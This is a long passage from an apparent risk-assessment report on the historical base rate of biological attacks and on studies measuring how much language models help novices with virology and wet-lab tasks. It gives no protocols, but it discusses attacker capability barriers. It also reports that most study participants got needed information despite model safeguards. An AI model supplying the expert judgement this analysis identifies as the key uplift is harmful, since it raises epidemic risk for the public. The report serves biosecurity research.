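In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to trace every public allegation that someone had used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent in the twentieth century. The 2001 revision confirms 180 cases that did not involve a government. In 137 of them the perpetrator only made a threat, often an anthrax hoax, and in ten more the perpetrator showed interest but obtained nothing. In the other 33 the perpetrator acquired an agent, and in 21 of these they used it or tried to.

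The 21 uses caused 881 casualties, including ten deaths. A religious cult and a Japanese doctor together caused 93 percent of the casualties. All ten deaths resulted from crimes without a political or religious aim, and most of the killers had chosen a particular victim.

*Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of terrorist incidents. *Going Viral*, an article on what COVID-19 meant for bioterrorism, reports 38 from the same database and years. Either figure is about 0.02 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks. Anthrax was the most common agent, and one suspected perpetrator carried out most of the attacks, so the database apparently lists a single series of letters as many separate events. Dividing 33 attacks by 50 years would therefore overstate how often a new attacker appears.

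The University of Maryland's START centre keeps a different database, which also includes plots that never became attacks. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but leaves out purely criminal cases. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 123 biological events in the database from 1990 to 2020. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a newer edition that runs to June 2024 and a separate pilot database of crimes.

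| Source | Period | What it includes | Biological events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Injured or ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Terrorism, crime, threats and hoaxes | 180 | 21 | 871 | 10 |
| Tin and colleagues (2022) | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks | 33 | 33 | 806 | 9 |
| Tin and colleagues (2023) | 1990–2020 | Ideological attacks and plots | 123 | not given | 59 | 19 |
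| Binder, main database | 1990–2024 | Ideological attacks and plots | about 132 | 28 | not given | not given |
| Binder, criminal database | mainly 2014–2023 | Crimes without an ideology | about 29 | 9 | not given | not given |

The large difference in injuries between the two counts by Tin and colleagues probably comes from one attack in 1984, which made 751 people ill and falls outside the later period. Without it, the count of 806 injuries falls to 55. The 19 deaths may include people who died from another cause, such as a bomb used in the same attack. Across all four kinds of weapon, Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths, while Binder counts 546 known deaths from the agents themselves.

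Excluding crimes also lowers the count. Binder notes that four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 were clearly criminal, so the main database omits them. A toxin is a poison made by a living organism. It can't multiply in the victim or spread to anyone else, so a toxin attack can't start an epidemic. About half of the biological events in the main database involved toxins, as did all of those in the criminal database. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempted attack in the main database has involved a toxin.

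A base rate is easy to set for small incidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year and assumes one a year, with at most tens of deaths. Actual deaths average less than one a year in every dataset that reports them. Natural pandemics have killed about 250,000 people a year since 1950, so biological attacks matter in this comparison only if one could be far deadlier than any so far.

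### Three cases

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, with *Salmonella*. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The cult wanted to keep local people from voting in an upcoming election, so it had no reason to choose anything deadlier. A nurse ran the attack with help from a trained laboratory technician. Carus found no other twentieth-century terrorist attack in which a biological agent verifiably made people ill.

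The attack shows that people with modest training can make hundreds of others sick. It is much weaker evidence that such people could cause an epidemic, because the illness was common and treatable and the outbreak did not grow into one.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people as part of a plan to seize control of Japan. Its members included skilled scientists, some with training in microbiology. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The cult attempted several biological attacks, but no one is known to have fallen ill from them. It then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

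Aum had far more money and people than a low-capability actor, so its failure is the best single piece of evidence that biological weapons are hard to make. Carus wrote in 2001 that too little was known to explain the failure, but later accounts point to mistakes at more than one stage of the work. If those accounts are right, the cult might have done better with more competent staff or better advice. For that reason, and because the programme is thirty years old, the case is less reassuring about future attempts than about past ones.

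The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a US Army laboratory, but he died in 2008 without standing trial. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by an individual in recent decades was the work of a specialist rather than a low-skill attacker.

Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the letters could not have started an epidemic either. Their political effect was far out of proportion to the death toll. Tin and colleagues note that the US government's biodefence budget grew nearly elevenfold in the thirteen years after the attacks. *Going Viral* suggests that fear and disruption were at least part of the sender's purpose.

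In the wider record, harm is also associated with training. In Carus's 180 cases, the perpetrators had some scientific or medical training in 23 and none in 36. He could not tell in the other 121, which were mostly hoaxes. The untrained perpetrators acquired an agent in only six cases and used one in only one case, in which a prisoner infected a guard with HIV. Access could also explain this pattern, because doctors and laboratory staff can get pathogens more easily and, in some of the murders, could reach the victims more easily.

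Binder reaches a similar conclusion from more recent cases. Most ideological attackers have little technical skill, and the few sophisticated biological cases are crimes by insiders who exploit their jobs to get materials or reach a target.

### Ricin

Unskilled plotters choose ricin, a toxin found in castor beans, more often than any other agent. Of the 123 events that Tin and colleagues found for 1990 to 2020, 51 involved ricin. Most of these cases end with an arrest and no victims.

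In 2011 the FBI arrested four men in Georgia over an alleged plot to release ricin. Agents had been monitoring the group's meetings for months, and prosecutors said the public was never in danger, according to The World's *Federal authorities thwart alleged ricin attack planned in Georgia* (2013). In 2020 Pascale Ferrier mailed homemade ricin from Canada to President Trump and to law enforcement officials in Texas. Border officers caught her when she tried to enter the United States with a loaded gun. CNN's *Dual citizen of France and Canada who mailed ricin to President Trump* quotes a prosecutor saying she failed to poison any of the officials in his district. She received 262 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign National Sentenced to Over 21 Years for Mailing Ricin to President*.

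Later cases have been similar. WTVR's *Military veteran from Virginia pleads guilty to illegal possession of ricin* (2024) covers a man who made ricin at home and tried to fake his death after falling out with a militia. In January 2025 a British court sentenced Axel Rudakubana, who had murdered three girls with a knife in Southport the previous summer. He had also made ricin, but there was no evidence that he used it. In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested three men and accused one of them, a doctor, of preparing ricin for an attack.

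These cases show that some people want to poison others and will break the law to get the means. The cases provide almost no evidence about whether the same people could produce a contagious virus, which is much harder. Counting ricin cases as "bioterrorism attempts" and then applying a success rate for epidemics would badly overstate the risk.

### Foiled and hidden plots

The datasets rely on public sources, so they miss the many plots that never become public. Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts he interviewed were confident that more than ten people a year intend such attacks, which would be over 30 times the public figure. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but it is plausible because American police forces have no general duty to report ideological plots that they stop locally.

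The number of known cases in a country also depends partly on how free its press is and how open its courts are. The United States accounts for 62 percent of the events in Binder's criminal database, a share Binder attributes mainly to accessible court records.

Other plotters give up before anyone notices. Binder lists 32 abandoned CBRN plots, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with ordinary weapons. One British couple planned to use ricin in 2016 and then switched to a bomb. Some successful bombers and gunmen may also have considered a biological attack first, without leaving any sign of it.

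Even a successful attack can go unrecognised. Health officials in Oregon at first blamed the 1984 outbreak on restaurant workers, and it took about a year to establish that it was deliberate. In theory, a small deliberate outbreak of a contagious disease could also pass for a natural one, although no evidence suggests that this has happened on a large scale.

As with unpublished laboratory infections, hidden failures have little effect on the estimated baseline risk. Suppose investigators know of ten serious but failed attempts to cause an epidemic, then discover 290 more. The number of attempts rises thirtyfold, but the estimated chance of success per attempt falls by about the same factor, so the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic hardly changes.

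However, the hidden failures matter a great deal for the risk from AI. If 300 people have tried and failed because they lacked knowledge, an AI model that supplies it could help many more people than if only ten had failed.

Some plots fail for reasons that better scientific advice would not fix, such as a plotter boasting to an informer. In studies Righetti cites, between 21 and 76 percent of lone attackers revealed something about their plans beforehand, depending on what counts as a leak. But the people most capable of the scientific work are probably more careful than average, so the typical plotter's carelessness is an unreliable guide to how the most dangerous ones would behave.

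Missing cases can distort estimates of how often plotters obtain a biological agent. In the START database, plotters obtained one in 26 of 130 attempts, or 20 percent. In Carus's older collection, terrorists who went beyond threats did so in 8 of 14 cases, or 57 percent. Righetti treats the higher figure as an overestimate because researchers are more likely to hear about a plotter who obtained something than about one who gave up early. Both figures cover only obtaining an agent, which is far short of causing an epidemic with it.

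### Lack of ability or lack of intent

Serious biological attacks are rare. Some researchers think this is because the people who want to carry them out cannot, and others think it is because hardly anyone wants to.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who studies past weapons programmes, is the best-known advocate of the first view. She argues that success depends on tacit knowledge, so someone who has all the instructions still has most of the work to do. In her account, even programmes with plenty of money and written records have struggled when they lacked the right people.

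Righetti sets out the main replies. Many of the case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory methods have become simpler since then. Beginners also differ widely in talent, so some may need years of practice while a few learn quickly. Those fast learners matter more than the average beginner when the event is rare. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most beginners could manage with online help.

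This disagreement dates back to at least the 1990s. In 1997 George Tenet, then acting head of the CIA, told Congress that simple laboratories could produce some chemical and biological weapons with relative ease. The following year David Franz, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute, argued that an effective mass-casualty attack would need either state support or a large, skilled and well-funded group. Aum Shinrikyo seemed to meet Franz's conditions and still failed, which suggests that he was closer to the truth at the time.

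The argument from intent is that most terrorists want attention, revenge or political concessions, and a gun or a bomb is a simpler way to get them. A contagious disease would also infect the attacker's own supporters. *Going Viral* argues that COVID-19 made this danger obvious and so probably deterred groups with limited goals, even if it encouraged some that want to destroy society. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people.

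Still, a few people have wanted this kind of catastrophe. Carus describes RISE, a tiny group in Chicago in the early 1970s that planned to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again. Lone attackers may also worry less than groups about harming their own side, because they have fewer allies to lose. *Going Viral* finds personal grudges, delusions or other idiosyncratic motives in about 17 percent of recorded bioterrorism incidents. People with such motives are hard to predict from any general theory of what terrorists want.

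There is also no shortage of people willing to kill strangers or acquaintances by unusual means. Binder identifies 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents and who together killed 203. All 12 were criminals, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. But people who are willing to kill five or twenty others do not necessarily want to start an epidemic.

Whether ability or intent is the main barrier largely determines how much AI could raise the risk. In these invented cases, the baseline risk is the same:

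| Main barrier | Serious attempts per year | Chance of success | Epidemics per year | Epidemics per year if AI raises the chance of success tenfold, or to 100% if that is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Intent | 0.02 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

AI adds 0.09 epidemics a year if ability is the barrier, but only 0.01 if intent is the barrier, because in that case half of the very few attempts would have succeeded without AI. We cannot tell from the historical record of epidemics which case is true, since both imply the same number of past epidemics.

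The number of attempts is more informative. Ten serious attempts a year would add up to 760 since 1950, and investigators should have found traces of many of them. Righetti estimates from case histories that only about two people with science degrees in the past 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. Even if the true number is 30 times as high, as some experts believe it is for ricin, that is about two a year. It therefore looks unlikely that attacks are rare only because people lack the ability, but a combination of limited ability and limited intent remains a plausible explanation.

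The two barriers are connected. Someone who thinks a project would take a year and has a 1 percent chance of working is less likely to begin than someone who expects a 20 percent chance after three months. A lack of attempts may therefore reflect difficulty as much as a lack of desire. If AI made success seem likely, the number of attempts could rise, even if the AI helped less than the attackers believed, so we can't treat the small number of past attempts as a ceiling on future ones.

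### What zero epidemics can establish

From 1950 to 2025, no individual or small group is known to have caused an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. As with the largest research-related pandemics, applying the rule of three to 76 years without an event gives an upper bound of 3.9 percent a year, and the working estimate is 0.5 percent.

That upper bound is about as high as the top of the range for natural pandemics with 10 million deaths, so it rules out very little. This table shows how likely a clean record would be at different true rates, and what each rate would mean if such an epidemic killed a million people on average:

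| True yearly rate | Chance of no event in 76 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 68% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 47% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 22% | 20,000 |
| 4% | 5% | 40,000 |

Suppose one analyst believes the rate is 0.01 percent and another believes it is 1 percent. Their expected tolls differ a hundredfold. But 76 years without an attack are only about twice as likely under the lower rate, so the record should roughly double the odds in its favour. Someone who began by giving the two views equal weight would end up about 68 percent confident in the lower rate. Another decade without an epidemic would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

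The early decades are also a poor guide to the present. In 1950 nobody outside a few laboratories could have done what a trained biologist can do today. If only the 26 years from 2000 to 2025 are comparable, the upper bound rises to 11.5 percent a year. Attacks also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that half of them involved individuals with no connection to a group.

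There have been too few attempts with contagious agents capable of spreading widely to calculate a useful rate at which they cause epidemics. None of the 28 biological attacks in Binder's main database caused an epidemic, which by the rule of three suggests that the chance per attack is below 11 percent. However, many of these attackers used toxins or anthrax, which could not have started an epidemic, so a fair test would exclude their attacks.

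Analysts also cannot fit a curve to past death tolls, as they do for natural epidemics. The anthrax letters killed five people, so the curve would have to extend to 2,000 times that toll to cover an epidemic with 10,000 deaths. An epidemic also differs from a poisoning because it can spread beyond the people first exposed. Estimates must therefore rest largely on judgements about how often people will attempt attacks, whether they have the ability to carry them out, and how far the disease would spread.

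### How past forecasts turned out

Experts have predicted a major biological attack for decades. In 1998 US officials reportedly told senators that there was a "high degree of likelihood" of an attack within ten years. The anthrax letters arrived three years later, so the forecast was correct if any deliberate release counts, but not if the officials meant an attack with mass casualties.

Carus saw an "explosion of interest" among criminals in the 1990s, when 153 of his 180 cases took place. He thought it increasingly likely that some group would become able to cause massive casualties. The surge was largely hoaxes and did not lead to what he feared. According to Binder, ideological CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten of any type. *Going Viral* finds only 11 bioterrorist incidents since 2012, all small.

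In a survey that Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent, Righetti reports. Small chemical attacks were already happening when the experts answered, so they must have had something more serious in mind. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out a series of chemical attacks in 2007, which made the forecast literally true, but no large biological attack followed.

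The US commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, gave a more specific date. It warned in December 2008 that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack happened by then. The commission's defenders can credit the precautions that governments took, but its critics can reply that a forecast with such a condition could never be proved wrong.

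A single miss is weak evidence against a forecast of about 50 percent, since an event with those odds fails to happen half the time. Several more years of data make the test stronger. A 50 percent chance over five years is equivalent to 13 percent a year. If that had been the true yearly risk of a mass-casualty biological attack since the end of 2008, the chance of reaching December 2026 without one would be about 8 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would be 83 percent, and at 0.01 percent a year, almost 100 percent.

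The record therefore counts heavily against the most alarming forecasts, at least if they referred to mass-casualty attacks. Anyone who now predicts such an attack within five years should explain why those years would differ from the past two decades. AI may be a good reason, but that claim needs its own evidence. The same record barely favours a forecast of 0.01 percent a year over one of 1 percent, so sceptics who were right about the past two decades have not shown that the risk is negligible. Forecasters could make their predictions easier to check by stating a minimum number of deaths, a deadline and whether chemical attacks count. Those details would have settled most of the arguments over the old predictions.

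## Measuring how much AI helps an unskilled person

AI could make the coming years more dangerous than the past two decades, but only if it helps would-be attackers do things they could not otherwise do. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already have, such as internet search. The cheapest way to look for uplift is to test what a model knows. A more informative method is to give people a task on a computer, some with AI and others with only the internet. The most informative studies put beginners in a wet lab, where people handle biological material by hand. These studies also take the longest, so their results describe older models.

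### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) contains questions on how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored higher than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the same pattern with its own private questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, experts scored 38 percent on a set of biology questions and the best models scored up to about 61 percent. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, experts scored 44 percent and the best models about 83 percent.

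These scores show that a model has much of an expert's knowledge, but not that a beginner can use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write the questions for such tests in technical language. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, what to ask next or whether the answer is wrong.

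A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that knows less than an expert is unlikely to turn a beginner into one, so companies used low scores to help rule out serious risk. Righetti explains in an essay for the AI evaluator METR (2026) that this no longer works because models now beat experts on most of the tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many test questions are no longer informative. Recent models have improved mainly on the difficult questions, which researchers think are more relevant to real-world risk.

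### Novices at a computer

Two studies from January 2024 were among the first to compare people with and without an LLM. The research organisation RAND had teams plan a biological attack, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave biologists and students written questions about how someone might create a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current AI.

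Later studies found much larger effects. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 34 percent of the AI group would, which is 3.4 times as many. If 50 percent of the internet group did, 82 percent of the AI group would, which is 1.6 times as many. Using such a result in a risk estimate therefore also requires the internet group's success rate.

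*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest computer-based study. Over two months, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did long coding tasks. Each of them had either AI or only the internet for all of their tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

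Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had taken four of the eight tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those four. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so if the novices took longer, part of their lead over the experts came from the extra time. The fourfold increase depends on how badly the internet group did. Many questions required people to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, which is very hard to do by guessing. When unaided accuracy is low, a modest gain in percentage points can be a large multiple. Going from 5 to 21 percent, for example, would be a roughly fourfold increase, but most answers would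 still be wrong.

In many cases the models scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so a participant would often have done better by copying a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the most out of the AI, so uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stayed the same. In a laboratory, however, somebody still has to do the work by hand. Scale AI, the company behind the study, also notes that participants would still have had to turn what they learned into real-world action.

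### First attempts in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten volunteers from the laboratory's staff, none of whom had ever worked in a wet lab, spent about three days on a routine genetic procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it.

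The difference is very weak evidence that AI helped, because with groups this small, the AI group would do at least this well about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so both groups' success rates are probably higher than they would have been without this help.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot, because they revealed two problems that knowledge tests would miss. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

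Romero-Severson and colleagues also warn against choosing a task that is too easy. If most people succeed without AI, there is little room for AI to help, so a study will find no uplift even if the AI is very good. They think trials of this kind should focus on recording how people use AI and where they fail, because people differ too much for formal statistical tests to work well. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but following it can't produce the number needed for a risk estimate.

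AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with an LLM can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no figures for people without AI, so the result can't show how much the LLM helped. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent.

### The Active Site trial

The strongest evidence so far comes from a randomised controlled trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying biology or a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

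Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and had a laboratory with all the necessary equipment, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try again as many times as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

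Three of the trial's five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core sequence, which stands in for the work of building a virus. For safety, the trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) did so.

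Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

| Task | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy over several generations. People with LLMs succeeded more often, and they did so about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. If LLMs made no difference, a gap in success rates this large in their favour would appear about 6 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance.

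Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 80 percent against 62.5 percent, and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The researchers also compared the groups on four separate tasks, and the chance that at least one of the four comparisons would look this strong by luck is close to 10 percent.

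Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that LLMs help at all is 85.5 percent. The estimate for finishing all three tasks in the core sequence is 1.32 times, so the single-task effect should not be multiplied across the three tasks, which would imply a near tripling. The researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

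They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. These results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. But the pattern suggests that LLMs helped people get started and get further. The probability that LLMs had some positive effect on progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

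### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so a couple of lucky people could have put either group ahead. The 95 percent interval for LLMs' effect on the success rate runs from a factor of 0.24 to a factor of 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs cutting the rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without LLMs and 40 percent with them, and superforecasters and specialists also predicted far more successes than there were. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

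The trial can still rule out very large effects under the conditions it tested. If LLMs had made people five times as likely to finish, about 25 of the 77 participants who had them should have finished, but only four did. The results suggest that LLMs from mid-2025 probably gave beginners a modest advantage, might have given them none, and did not make them competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

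The success rate without AI is also useful, because nobody had measured it well before. In a fully equipped laboratory, 93 percent of people who had only the internet failed to complete three simplified tasks. But more than half succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

That fits the argument of *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. They think people treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier when it covers very different skills. In their view, beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. If they are right, inexperience is less of a barrier than many people assume, even without AI. But AI would also help less with basic skills,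 since people can learn them without it. The largest uplift would come from an AI that supplied the expert's judgement.

### How the conditions affect the result

The participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. They did each task separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. The success rates in both groups are therefore higher than a person working alone outside a professional laboratory could expect. The effect on the difference between the groups is less clear. If AI is useful for planning and organising a project, the trial did not measure some of the uplift. But if the missing stages depend mainly on money and access, AI would help less with a real project than it did in the trial.

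Participants also had only 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas a determined person might keep trying for a year or more. With more time, more people in both groups would have finished. The LLM group might have pulled ahead, since more of its members were partway through. Or the internet group might have caught up, since speed matters less without a deadline. Longer trials could settle this and would also produce more successes to count.

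Many participants had little experience with AI. They had four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of a failed experiment. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Participants with LLMs were less convinced in the last week than in the second that the models were helping. Over the same period, those without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them.

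The trial gives only limited support for the idea that skilled users would have done much better. People who used the LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is the opposite of what AISI saw in its internal studies. However, people can use a model a lot without using it well, and those who are stuck will probably ask more questions. Four hours of training may also have been too little to show what a practised user can do.

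The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological requests, so in this respect the trial gives a high estimate of the help available from a public chatbot with working safeguards. It better reflects what the models could do, and the risk if someone bypasses the safeguards or uses a model without them.

The participants also differed from real attackers. Most were university students, so they were probably better at learning technical material than the average low-capability actor. They worked for pay and a bonus, and may have been less driven than someone obsessed with a plan. The rules also barred them from asking anyone for help, in person or online. A real beginner could get help from other people, and would then gain less from AI.

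### Wrong advice and newer models

The age of the models is the biggest reason to doubt that the result still holds. Most of the trial used models available in June 2025. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to make much difference.

SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat records and laboratory notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines molecular cloning, the one task where the LLM group did worse. Cloning begins with a planning stage at the computer, where participants choose the right components and a suitable method. An LLM ought to be most useful at this stage.

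Poor hands-on skills appear to explain fewer of the LLM group's failures than the original analysis suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct ones and only 12 completed the task, which implies a 21 percent success rate at the bench. But many people had requested several components, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent.

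So wrong advice, or advice that participants misunderstood, probably held the LLM group back as much as poor manual skill did. Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models often gave incorrect answers on this task. Participants with LLMs requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group would have completed the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the internet group, which would be an uplift of about 1.8 instead of slightly less than one. This rough estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right components may also have been better at the practical work.

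Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect new trials to find more uplift. Their evidence covers the quality of the advice but not how many beginners would succeed with it. Still, many people in the 2025 trial failed at a stage that this improvement affects, so 1.4 is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate for late 2026. The upper limit of 2.62 is also much less informative now, because it rules out larger effects only for models more than a year old.

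Trials will always lag behind the models. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. In his METR essay, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quick tests on each new model in between. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predict results in real laboratory work. Active Site plans to repeat its study.

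Righetti accepts that this only works if a company can tighten its safeguards after a trial finds a problem. A company cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. He therefore thinks developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. He gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. Added to the internet group's 6.6 percent, that would more than triple the success rate.

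### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some critics think trials like this one study the wrong people. A complete beginner has so much to learn that even excellent help may leave them well short of causing an epidemic. Someone with a few years of training needs less help and can tell when an AI is wrong. On this view, AI will make trained people dangerous first, and a trial with beginners would detect the problem too late.

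The risk AI adds depends partly on how likely people are to succeed without it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 untrained people each have a 0.001 percent chance of success, and AI raises it tenfold to 0.01 percent. That adds 0.09 expected successes. If AI triples the chance for 20 trained people, from 1 to 3 percent, it adds 0.4. The trained group accounts for most of the added risk, even though its chance of success rises by a smaller factor. If there were 10,000 untrained people, they would account for most of it instead, so the result also depends on how many people of each kind would try.

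The critics' point is a reason to run other trials as well, but not to stop testing novices. If AI enabled novices to do this work, far more people could attempt an attack, and only a trial with novices can test directly whether it does. Novices are also easier to recruit than experts, and researchers can judge them on standard tasks with a clear pass mark. Righetti agrees that the 2025 trial tested only one way AI might add to the risk. He wants researchers to start piloting studies with experts now, because success in original research is harder to define and such studies need stricter oversight.

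It is also hard to judge from an average result how much AI helps the fastest learners, who matter most when success is rare. In the internet group, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The trial found no sign that LLMs helped such people more or less than others, but it could examine this only for cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks. With an average uplift of 1.4, the effect on the few beginners who learn fastest could therefore be much larger, or there could be no effect on them if they would have managed without AI.

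## Turning measured help into a yearly probability of an epidemic

The novice trial measured how LLMs changed beginners' chances of completing laboratory tasks. To turn that result into a yearly probability of an epidemic, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail for other reasons, and how often a release would spread. The most detailed estimate is in Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. It covers individuals and very small groups who try to cause an epidemic of at least 10,000 deaths with an engineered virus.

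### The model

Righetti multiplies six inputs:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

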